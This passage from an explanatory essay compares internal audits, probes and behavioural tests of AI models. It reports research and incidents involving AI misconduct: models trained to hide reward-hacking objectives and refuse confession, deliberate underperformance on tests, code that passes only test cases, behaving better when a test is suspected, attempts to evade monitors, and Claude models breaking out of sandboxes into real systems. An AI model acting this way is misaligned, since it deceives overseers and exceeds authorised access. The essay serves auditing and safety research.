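But the effects cancel only when both phrases are present. Suppose Andy quarrels with Charlie and walks away, then Bob swings the shovel and Charlie survives. "Assault" is the wrong answer for Andy, but an effect of +0.93 would raise its probability from, say, 35% to 58%. In another case, Andy does assault Charlie, and Bob then kills Charlie without using a shovel. An effect of −1.04 would lower the probability of "Assault" from, say, 65% to 40%, so the model may reject the correct charge.

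This is a good reason not to dismiss the flags, but it assumes that the effects carry over to other cases. The auditor can test that assumption by writing such cases and running the model on them. If the answers stay correct across a few dozen varied examples, the flags are probably false alarms for that use.

The frequency of such cases also matters. Suppose that 2% of a court's cases involve an armed co-defendant and no death, and that the shovel's effect changes the answer in a tenth of those. The fault then causes one wrong judgment in 500, which is serious for a court. Yet a random sample of 100 cases would contain only about two of them and probably no wrong answer.

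An auditor can also look for suitable cases in existing data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, selects training examples that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue suggests. It then checks whether the model gives the suggested label more often in these examples than in examples without the cue. If the model gave that label in 30% of 200 examples with the cue and 20% of 200 without it, the difference would be statistically significant (one-sided p-value of about 0.01).

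For the shovel, the auditor would collect cases where a co-defendant used a weapon and the defendant was not guilty of assault. Armed fights may differ from other cases in many ways, so a difference in rates wouldn't prove that the weapon caused it. *UNMASK* therefore uses this comparison only to choose which cues to test counterfactually, by changing the text and observing the model's answer.

The laboratory behind the legal audit also published *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which treats groups of interactions whose effects almost entirely cancel as likely noise that contributes little to a prediction. If this is right, many flags in the legal audit are false alarms, because the reliable-effect ratio counts such effects at full size. But the paper measures the sum of many interactions, which can't show whether the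 effects of the shovel and the death would still cancel in a different case.

### Disputed labels and co-defendants

A flag can also be false because the label behind it is wrong. In Andy's case, 11 of the 160 votes on the ten phrases (7%) went against the majority, compared with 8 (5%) in the coma case and none in the robbery case. Even a low rate of disagreement matters when every case has ten phrases. If a randomly chosen annotator had labelled each phrase in Andy's case, there would have been about a 52% chance that at least one label differed from the majority's.

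An auditor could calculate the ratio separately for each annotator and report the range. They could also report the vote behind each flag, which would show that the label for "with a shovel" is more secure than the one for "hit", though even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

A more basic problem is that a model may need the forbidden phrases to tell two defendants apart. Suppose the text given to a sound model shows that Charlie died, but "hit" is masked, so it is less clear who attacked him. The model lowers the score for "Assault" by 1 because Andy might be guilty of something worse. When "hit" is visible, it is clear that Bob was the attacker, so the model raises the score back by 1. The decomposition gives "death" an effect of −1 and the pair "hit" and "death" an effect of +1.

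This hypothetical model uses Bob's act to rule out Andy as the killer, as a court should. But both interactions contain forbidden phrases, so the scoring rules count both as unreliable. To tell this apart from a real mix-up, an auditor can change the case so that Andy swings the shovel instead of Bob. The score for Andy's charge should then change a lot. If it stays about the same, the model is probably not distinguishing who acted.

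### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate audit produces mostly false alarms when harmful patterns are rare. Suppose an audit checks 1,000 of a model's patterns, of which 2% are harmful, and flags 95% of the harmful patterns and 5% of the harmless ones. The percentages are invented, but 1,000 patterns is realistic, since 100 legal cases with about ten salient interactions each would produce that many.

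| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flags (28%) are correct, so a developer who delayed release over every flag would be wrong nearly three times out of four. If 20% of the patterns were harmful, about 83% of the same audit's flags would be correct. Interpreting a flag therefore requires some idea of how common harmful patterns are.

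The legal audit flags far more than this, over half of all interactions. If only 2% of interactions cause wrong decisions, at most 4% of the flags can be correct, even if the audit finds all of the harmful interactions. The real share of harmful interactions is unknown and may well be higher in these models, but it would have to be more than 25% for most of the flags to be correct.

A follow-up test can remove most of the false flags. Suppose the auditor checks each of the 68 flags by editing cases, and this test confirms 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. About 17 true flags and two or three false ones remain, so 87% of the confirmed flags are true. However, the two tests together miss about three of the 20 harmful patterns, while the first test alone misses about one. This calculation assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's, which may not hold if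 both use the same cases.

### Probes at low false-alarm rates

Probes of a network's internal activity have the same base-rate problem. A probe produces a score, so the auditor can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but the probe then misses more faults.

The table shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses for a hypothetical probe. At its lowest threshold, the probe has the same error rates as the audit above. Its scores for harmful and harmless patterns follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and 2% of patterns are harmful.

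| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True flags per 1,000 patterns | False flags per 1,000 patterns | Share of flags that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 1% | 83% | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 12 | 1 | 92% |

At the strictest setting, nearly every flag is worth investigating, but the probe misses 42% of the harmful patterns. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this. Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure, because at a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless examples produce only one false alarm on average.

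A more serious problem is that a probe may detect the wrong thing. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines probes trained to recognise concepts from equal numbers of positive and negative examples. These probes are often highly accurate but rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. For example, a probe for boats might respond to water. The researchers show this by comparing each ordinary probe with one they deliberately trained to detect those accompanying features.

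A probe like this can have a low false-alarm rate in the laboratory and a high one in use. If few of the harmless test images show water, the boat probe will rarely raise a false alarm in testing, but it would often raise one at a beach. An auditor who sets the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate in the laboratory has to measure the rate again on cases from the intended use. The equal split between positive and negative examples is another reason for caution, because harmful cases are usually much rarer in use.

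*Auditing the Judge* counts the errors left among answers released without review. This count is more useful for a release decision because it reflects both how often the probe misses errors and how common errors are.

### What the audit can miss

An audit can miss a fault because the sampled cases never trigger it. If a phrase that changes the verdict appears in one case in 1,000, a random sample of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of leaving it out. Even a perfect decomposition of the sampled cases would then miss the fault.

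The fault may also depend on text that nobody listed as a part. Chen and colleagues condensed the case descriptions from CAIL2018 before the audit, keeping details such as the time, place, people and events. If a court's name or a standard phrase in the original descriptions affected the model's answer, condensing them could have removed the trigger. If the trigger stayed in the text but outside the ten phrases, it could have altered all the effects without appearing in any of them. An auditor can look for such faults by running the model on both versions of each description and investigating any case in which the answer changes.

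Some faults lie inside a single part, such as the phrase "Charlie stabbed Bob with a knife". Its effect can show that the phrase matters to the judgment on Andy, but not whether the knife, the stabbing or Charlie's name is responsible. A model might give the same answer if the phrase were "Bob stabbed Charlie". Splitting the phrase would help, but replacing one word at a time and comparing the answers takes less work.

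The experts and the model can also share a mistake. Suppose a new law excludes a defendant's past convictions as evidence of guilt, but both the experts and the training data follow the old rule. The experts label the convictions relevant, the model relies on them, and the ratio goes up. Adding more experts with the same training would make the vote more convincing without correcting the mistake. An auditor would be more likely to notice it by asking experts from outside that group, or by comparing the model's answers with recent appeal decisions.

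Error rates measured on accidental faults also say little about faults that someone, or the model itself, deliberately conceals.

### Fine-tuning after the audit

Finally, a model can develop a fault after the audit. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on examples of the desired task. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tracked interactions during fine-tuning in language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used datasets about emotions, law and general instructions, and fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

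They found that most of the interactions that disappeared did so within roughly the first 1,000 training steps. These were mostly high-order interactions whose effects cancelled out. The surviving interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases, interactions shared with a different language model made up over half of their total effect. With further training, the surviving interactions grew stronger, and many new high-order interactions appeared, again with effects that largely cancelled out. They conclude that fine-tuning first removes noise and then mainly adds overfitted patterns.

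An audit done before fine-tuning therefore describes the fine-tuned model poorly, even if the fine-tuning was brief. The researchers did not score the interactions against expert labels, so how much the reliable-effect ratio would change is unknown. In principle, it could change a lot. Suppose a model has 60 units of reliable effect and 40 of unreliable effect, for a ratio of 60%. If early fine-tuning removes 10 reliable and 30 unreliable units, the ratio rises to 83%. If later training adds 40 unreliable units, it falls to 50%. A developer could audit the model when its ratio is highest and then release a later version.

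The study may overstate how many interactions are new. By its definition, an interaction that drops below the salience threshold once can never count as preserved again. If it later rises above the threshold again, it counts as newly emerged, although the model had it from the start. Interactions close to the threshold could therefore inflate the counts of both removed and newly emerged interactions.

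An auditor should also be careful with the word "noise". The researchers apply it to an interaction partly because a different language model doesn't share it. But other models wouldn't share a fault peculiar to one model either. If fine-tuning taught a model to favour certain occupations, the new interactions might look like overfitting, even though the auditor needs to find them.

The safest response is to repeat the audit whenever the weights change. The auditor has to run the model again but can reuse the experts' labels. Rerunning the old cases helps the auditor check whether known faults have returned or become stronger. But fine-tuning may make the model sensitive to something outside the original phrases, so the auditor should add new cases that resemble the fine-tuning data and have experts choose and label the phrases in them.

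## Comparing internal audits with red-teaming and behavioural tests

Repeating an interaction audit after each round of fine-tuning takes computing power and expert time that a developer could spend on red-teaming or behavioural tests instead. A tester can compare the methods directly by planting a fault in a model, having auditors with different tools search that same model, and counting how many find the fault.

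### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, all auditors need the same budget, including the model runs made inside a tool. Decomposing one legal case with ten phrases takes 1,024 runs. A behavioural tester could use that many runs to try 32 occupations for the victim in each of 32 cases. If an internal audit detects a bias towards certain occupations, it has outperformed behavioural testing only if a behavioural tester with the same budget misses that bias.

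The behavioural tester should also be allowed to use anything the model says, including its explanations of its own answers. Otherwise, an internal tool may be credited with finding a rule that the model would have stated if asked. *Pando* calls this problem the elicitation confounder and derives a bound on how much an internal tool can add.

Suppose an auditor has to predict a model's yes-or-no decision Y on a new input X. The auditor has a record D of earlier inputs and answers, the model's own explanation V, and perhaps the output W of an internal tool. If Acc* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

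0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about Y when D, V and X are already known. If W adds none, I is zero and the tool can't raise the best possible accuracy. Otherwise, the bound is loose, allowing a gain of five percentage points from as little as 0.005 nats of information, compared with 0.69 nats in the result of a fair coin toss. The formula also describes a perfect auditor. A real auditor may overlook things in the record, so a tool that only makes them easier to see can still help.

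### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective involving reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. They also trained the model to conceal this objective, then had four teams investigate it without telling them what was wrong.

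*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game in which four teams with different access to a model looked for its concealed objective, and three found it. This is good evidence that people can uncover a concealed objective, but weak evidence about which kind of access matters. Even if every team had a 75% chance of success regardless of access, exactly one of the four would fail 42% of the time. In another auditing game, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

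People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

The researchers created 56 models. They installed each behaviour in two ways, using either chat transcripts that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate unrevealing answers or by using a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

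The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, so every overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
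| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (internal) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. It can also write the user's next message, or continue an answer that the auditor has started (prefilling). With automatic prompts, a second language model writes many varied inputs, runs them and returns all the results.

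Petri did slightly worse than ordinary chat overall but was better at finding some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs, the agent using Petri's summaries noticed that models deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 runs for chat alone. It noticed excessive concern with animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. A developer would therefore learn more from using both methods than from using only the one with the higher average.

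The researchers also tested five internal tools:

- Two kinds of steering, which push the model's internal activity towards honesty or confession.
- Sparse autoencoders, which split the activity into learned features.
- The logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were about to produce the model's next word.
- Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activity in words.

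The internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder concealment training. The rate stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from transcripts and received the same concealment training. For models given the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

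This is disappointing, because concealment is one of the main reasons for looking inside a model. But black-box tools also did poorly on the hardest models, which were made using both transcripts and the stronger training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the internal tools. The 25,000-token limit did not include the tools' own output, so the automatic prompts gave the black-box auditor extra queries and the help of a second model. The benchmark also has no clean models, and the agent always submits ten guesses, so it measures detection but not false alarms. With a real model, an auditor would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right.

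### Good evidence that the auditor does not use

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder provided a useful clue by finding features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

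The agent made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent interpreted this as flattery. When it could use text completion without automatic prompts, it did not try the tool in two-thirds of runs.

Some tools also created false leads. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its budget investigating them.

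Internal evidence helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with automatic prefilling, which requires no internal access. None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. But when that model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer.

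### When the model explains itself

*AuditBench* uses models trained to keep quiet about the fault. *Pando* also covers models that explain themselves truthfully and models that give a false explanation. *Pando* consists of 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each copy is given ten pieces of information and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of them.

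A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned only to give answers, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant information. An AI auditor tried to work out a model's rule from ten of its answers, and a second AI system used the auditor's rule to predict the model's other decisions.

| Information besides the ten answers | Truthful explanation | No explanation | Misleading explanation |
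| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (internal) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients (internal) | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder (internal) | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens (internal) | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing (internal) | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Each figure is the average accuracy of the predictions, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Asking the model for an explanation was the most effective method when the explanation was truthful, but it slightly lowered the auditor's accuracy when the explanation was misleading. Gradients and relevance patching, a related method, raised accuracy by about three to five points when the explanation was missing or misleading. The other internal tools made little difference.

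The helpful tools measured how much each piece of information influenced the decision. The researchers checked this by analysing why a tool's scores varied between pieces of information. Whether a piece was part of the hidden rule accounted for an additional 55.5% of the variation for relevance patching, but at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder.

A black-box program also came close to the best internal tool. It generated decision trees that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote among them. Its accuracy was 78.5% for models with misleading explanations, compared with 78.7% for relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and the rule was a decision tree. The result still suggests that better analysis of the same ten answers could provide much of the benefit of the internal tools.

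Internal access was more valuable when answers were scarce. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points when the explanation was missing or misleading. But for complicated rules that used four pieces of information, every method scored between 57% and 61% on models that gave no explanation, little better than always guessing the more common answer, which could be right up to 60% of the time.

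In all of these tests, the ten inputs were random. A real auditor could choose each query after seeing the previous answer and change one detail at a time, which would probably help black-box testing most.

### Models that state their bias

How researchers build a test model can also determine which method performs best. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned only to give answers. The training had damaged their general abilities. For example, their written reasoning scored only 46.7% as high as the original model's for naturalness. When asked to explain a decision, one of them wrote nothing, but a version that the researchers retrained more gently on the same task gave reasons.

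The "no explanation" models in *Pando* may therefore give no explanation partly because training damaged them. This damage may also make internal tools look worse than they are. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most with retraining.

Wang and colleagues then built their own test models by training Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases. Each model either diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, recommended aggressive treatment for young patients or chose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained only the choice of answer, so any reasoning the models wrote came from abilities they already had.

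An AI auditor tested 163 of these models, three times each. In each audit, it received ten biased answers from the model, questioned the model for up to 15 turns and described the bias. A judge scored the description from 1 to 5.

Black-box audits worked best on models whose written reasoning revealed their bias. The researchers measured this as the share of biased answers in which the reasoning explicitly used the patient's race, gender or age. Its correlation with black-box success was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect association. Some of this correlation may come from differences between the three biases, since auditors found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. But the result fits the *Pando* findings. Because black-box auditing does well when a model discloses its reasons, a high success rate on such models is weak evidence that it would work on a model that conceals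 them.

Internal tools did not reliably help where black-box auditing was weakest. All three that the researchers tried improved the audits for race, where black-box auditing already did best. For age, where it did worst, honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points.

### Bias that an output test missed

A behavioural test can also miss a fault if the tester changes the wrong words in the input. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) changes a concept such as gender directly inside the model, so the tester doesn't have to choose which words to change.

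They begin with texts that express the concept to different degrees and find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to it. This direction is the steering vector, v. For each loan application, they remove any explicit mention of gender and change the activity h at one layer to

h′ = (h − ρ·v̂) + λ·v

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how far h already points in that direction. Subtracting ρ·v̂ removes the gender signal that remains in the application, for example from the applicant's occupation. The auditor then adds a chosen amount of the signal, varying λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The slope of the model's decisions against λ measures the model's sensitivity to gender.

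The researchers tested this on simulated decisions about credit, criminal convictions, university admissions and medical diagnoses. For admissions and diagnoses, steering and ordinary output tests both found little bias, which suggests that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. For credit, the methods disagreed. The table shows the rate at which the models predicted bad credit for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points, so a negative number means bias against men.

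| Model | Stating the gender | Steering, with two different vectors | Adding a strongly gendered name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 and −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 and −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 and −1.78 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −3.66 and −2.15 | −1.84 |

The steering figures are slopes and the others are differences between groups, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. Even so, stating the applicant's gender made Llama 3.1 look almost unbiased, while steering suggested a clear bias. A different output test, which added names that are almost always male or female, then confirmed the bias. For Fin-Llama3, a finance model, the name test and steering also showed bias in the same direction, whereas stating the gender showed it in the opposite direction.

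Steering therefore found a real bias that one output test had missed. But another output test also found the bias, and anyone able to query the model could have run that second test. The internal audit was most useful as a reason to keep looking for bias. The size of the bias also depends on the applicants. For Llama 3.1, it shrank to −0.54 when the researchers included less strongly gendered names.

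The conviction task is harder to interpret. The only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream English. One of the models was SaulLM, the legal model that used Bob's shovel in judging Andy. In the output test, SaulLM convicted black defendants 2.9 points more often when dialect indicated race, but 14.7 points less often when race was stated. Steering towards "black" raised convictions, with a slope of 19.7 for one vector and 4.6 for the other.

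Steering and stating the race also gave conflicting results in the other three models, and no further output test settled the conflict. If a court's files state the defendant's race, the output test that includes it is probably the better guide to how the model would behave there. Steering shows that a concept can influence the model's decisions, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain which words in real inputs have that influence.

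### What this implies for interaction decomposition

None of these trials tested interaction decomposition, so their success rates don't apply to it. The trials do give some idea of where it might work.

The *Pando* results are encouraging because the internal tools that helped were those that measured how much each piece of information influenced the decision. Interaction decomposition measures this too, along with the influence of combinations of information. It doesn't rely on the model's explanations, so false ones shouldn't distort its results.

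The comparison is uneven, however, because decomposing the ten *Pando* inputs would take 10,240 model runs, while the black-box auditor saw only ten answers. With 10,240 queries, a black-box auditor could vary every piece of information many times and would probably discover most of these rules, which use at most four pieces. It could also find thresholds, which masking doesn't reveal. If a model approves cars with more than 200 horsepower, masking the horsepower shows that it matters, but not that the limit is 200.

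Interaction decomposition is less suited to the open-ended search in AuditBench because the auditor has to start with an input that triggers the fault and an answer to score. To catch the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, an auditor would have to examine a conversation in which the user mentions working there and choose that phrase as one of the parts. Enthusiasm that grows over a long conversation has no single answer to decompose. The method fits fixed decisions better, such as naming an offence or approving a loan.

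The tool-to-agent gap could also affect the legal experts who read the interactions. Even if "a judge" appears on the list, an expert still has to notice it among the other effects and work out what to test next. A trial should therefore compare the number of faults these experts find with the number their colleagues find by changing the cases directly, using the same time and number of model runs. Without such a trial, there is no good reason to assume that interaction decomposition finds more faults than careful behavioural testing.

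### What developers report before release

AI companies already combine internal and behavioural evidence when they release a model. Anthropic's public documents show in some detail how much each contributes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Four further claims support this one, covering experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process, and the alignment assessment, which is a set of tests and investigations of the finished model. Evidence from inside the model belongs mainly to the alignment assessment, so it supports only part of the argument.

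METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. An outside check of this kind can find gaps in the argument, but it can't confirm the internal findings.

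Anthropic's August report also discusses why the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models being tested to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

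Anthropic found the incidents by searching records of what its models had done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, and that a fourth was in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The higher risk rating therefore came from behavioural evidence, and the missed incident shows that such evidence also depends on which records people search.

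Internal evidence had a more visible part in the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The behavioural results looked good. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

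But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. To look for this recognition inside the model, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored the findings. The judge concluded that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had affected a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

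These numbers come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which fairly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, but only in the 57% where it doesn't treat the situation as a test. The rate within that 57% is about 1.8%, which may be closer to the rate in real use. If awareness makes no difference, the rate in real use may be 1%. Anthropic could learn more about the effect by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and repeating the audits.

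The internal evidence thus gave a reason to trust the behavioural tests less, but it did not stop the release. Anthropic rated the risk as low, using interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic considered several supporting claims, including the one based on the alignment assessment, weaker than before because the model was more capable. Anthropic kept its conclusion because it believed the remaining evidence was more than sufficient. Neither commentator describes an internal finding that would have been enough to block the release.

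Other companies' published methods are mostly behavioural. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews and red-teaming, and that Google DeepMind uses automated tests and specialist red teams. In October 2026, OpenAI also described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. These tests check whether the company would notice misbehaviour after it starts, which is useful even if no audit can predict that misbehaviour.

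### Gaps in the behavioural tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on improving behavioural tests. It explains that these tests help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs and what further safety training should address. The company warns that a safety claim is unreliable if the test behind it is unsound.

Many tests send a single request and check whether the model refuses. Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who wants help with a romance scam but presents it as finding a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless on its own, and only the whole conversation reveals the intention. Anthropic therefore recommends having a second AI model play the user and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

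Testing a model over many turns can give considerably different results from testing it on a single turn. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer at each turn, and the turns are independent, it has a 33% chance of giving at least one in 20 turns. A single-turn test would measure only the 2% rate.

Refusal rates can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well, but it may fail a person who needs a sympathetic answer and information about where to get help. Anthropic recommends counting unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and asking specialists such as psychologists what a good answer would be.

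Behavioural tests can also mislead when the test questions appear in the training data or when an AI judge overlooks harmful content because the answer includes a warning. AI judges can also agree only modestly with people on specialised work. In Anthropic's test of judging safety research proposals, the model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time.

Changes to the behavioural tests, such as longer conversations, new questions and better judges, can address most of these gaps. They are less likely to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, because it may still recognise a more realistic test. Internal evidence is more clearly useful for this problem, provided that someone also measures how much the recognition changes the model's behaviour.

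### What each method shows, needs and overlooks

| Method | What it can show | What it needs | What it overlooks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural testing | How often a model fails on the tested cases, and whether changing a detail changes the answer | Queries, suitable cases and a reliable way to judge answers | Faults that the cases don't trigger, and good behaviour that occurs only in tests |
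| Red-teaming | That a particular failure is possible | Skilled people or AI agents, many queries and preferably internal access | Failures the team doesn't find, and how often a failure occurs in normal use |
| Asking the model to explain itself | The model's rule, if the explanation is faithful | Queries and a model that can describe its reasons | Anything the model leaves out or misstates |
| Searching transcripts | What a model did in recorded tests or use | Complete records and a reliable filter | Records outside the search, and situations that haven't occurred yet |
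| Interaction decomposition | Which chosen phrases raise or lower an answer's score, alone or together | Output probabilities, a way to mask phrases, 1,024 runs for ten phrases and expert labels | Text outside the chosen phrases, and whether an effect causes wrong decisions |
| Gradients and relevance patching | Which parts of an input influence a decision | The model's weights and a decision to explain | Exact thresholds, and rules that the examined inputs don't reveal |
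| Steering vectors | Whether changing a concept inside the model changes its decisions | Control over internal activity, and texts that express the concept | Concepts nobody thought to test, and which real inputs have the same effect |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders and other readouts | What information is present inside the model, such as signs that it recognises a test | Internal activity, and tools whose error rates are known | Whether the model uses the information, and concepts that the tool can't represent |

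## What testing and formal proof can bound

Among the methods compared so far, only behavioural testing can put an upper bound on a model's error rate in use, and only if the tester draws cases at random from that use. Formal proof can support a stronger claim, but usually about a much narrower set of inputs.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of the cases in its intended use, and a tester draws N of those cases independently and at random. The model handles each one correctly with probability 1 − p, so the probability of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^N. After a clean test, the tester rules out every value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05, so

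p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. In medicine, this is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, quoting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, recommends the rule to surgeons because a technique with no complications so far isn't necessarily safe.

The 95% means that a model whose failure rate exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a passing model is below the limit also depends on how plausible a high failure rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

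The formula holds only if the cases are independent. If a tester writes ten versions of each of ten cases, and the versions of a case always succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26% instead of 3%.

The tester also can't keep running tests until one shows no failures. A model that fails on 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 100 cases without a failure. If a developer tests ten such models on fresh cases, there is a 39% chance that at least one passes.

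### What 100 clean audits bound

Chen and colleagues audited 100 cases per task. If an auditor draws that many cases at random from a court's workload and the audit flags none of them, the zero-failure bound implies that the audit would flag at most about 3% of the court's cases.

That is a limit on flags, and the court cares about wrong decisions. If the audit flags a share d of the cases that the model decides wrongly, the rate of wrong decisions is at most about 3%/d:

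| Share of wrong decisions that the audit flags | Limit on the rate of wrong decisions |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 0% | No limit |

For interaction decomposition, d is unknown and may be close to zero for some kinds of fault. More clean audits wouldn't help rule out faults that the audit can't detect.

A tester who knows the correct judgments can count wrong answers directly. If the model answers all 100 test cases correctly, the upper bound on its rate of wrong decisions is about 3%. The test takes 100 model runs, while an interaction audit of the same cases takes 102,400. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 correct answers. An interaction audit of that many cases would take about 3.1 million runs and 30,000 phrase labels.

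### Test miles and road deaths

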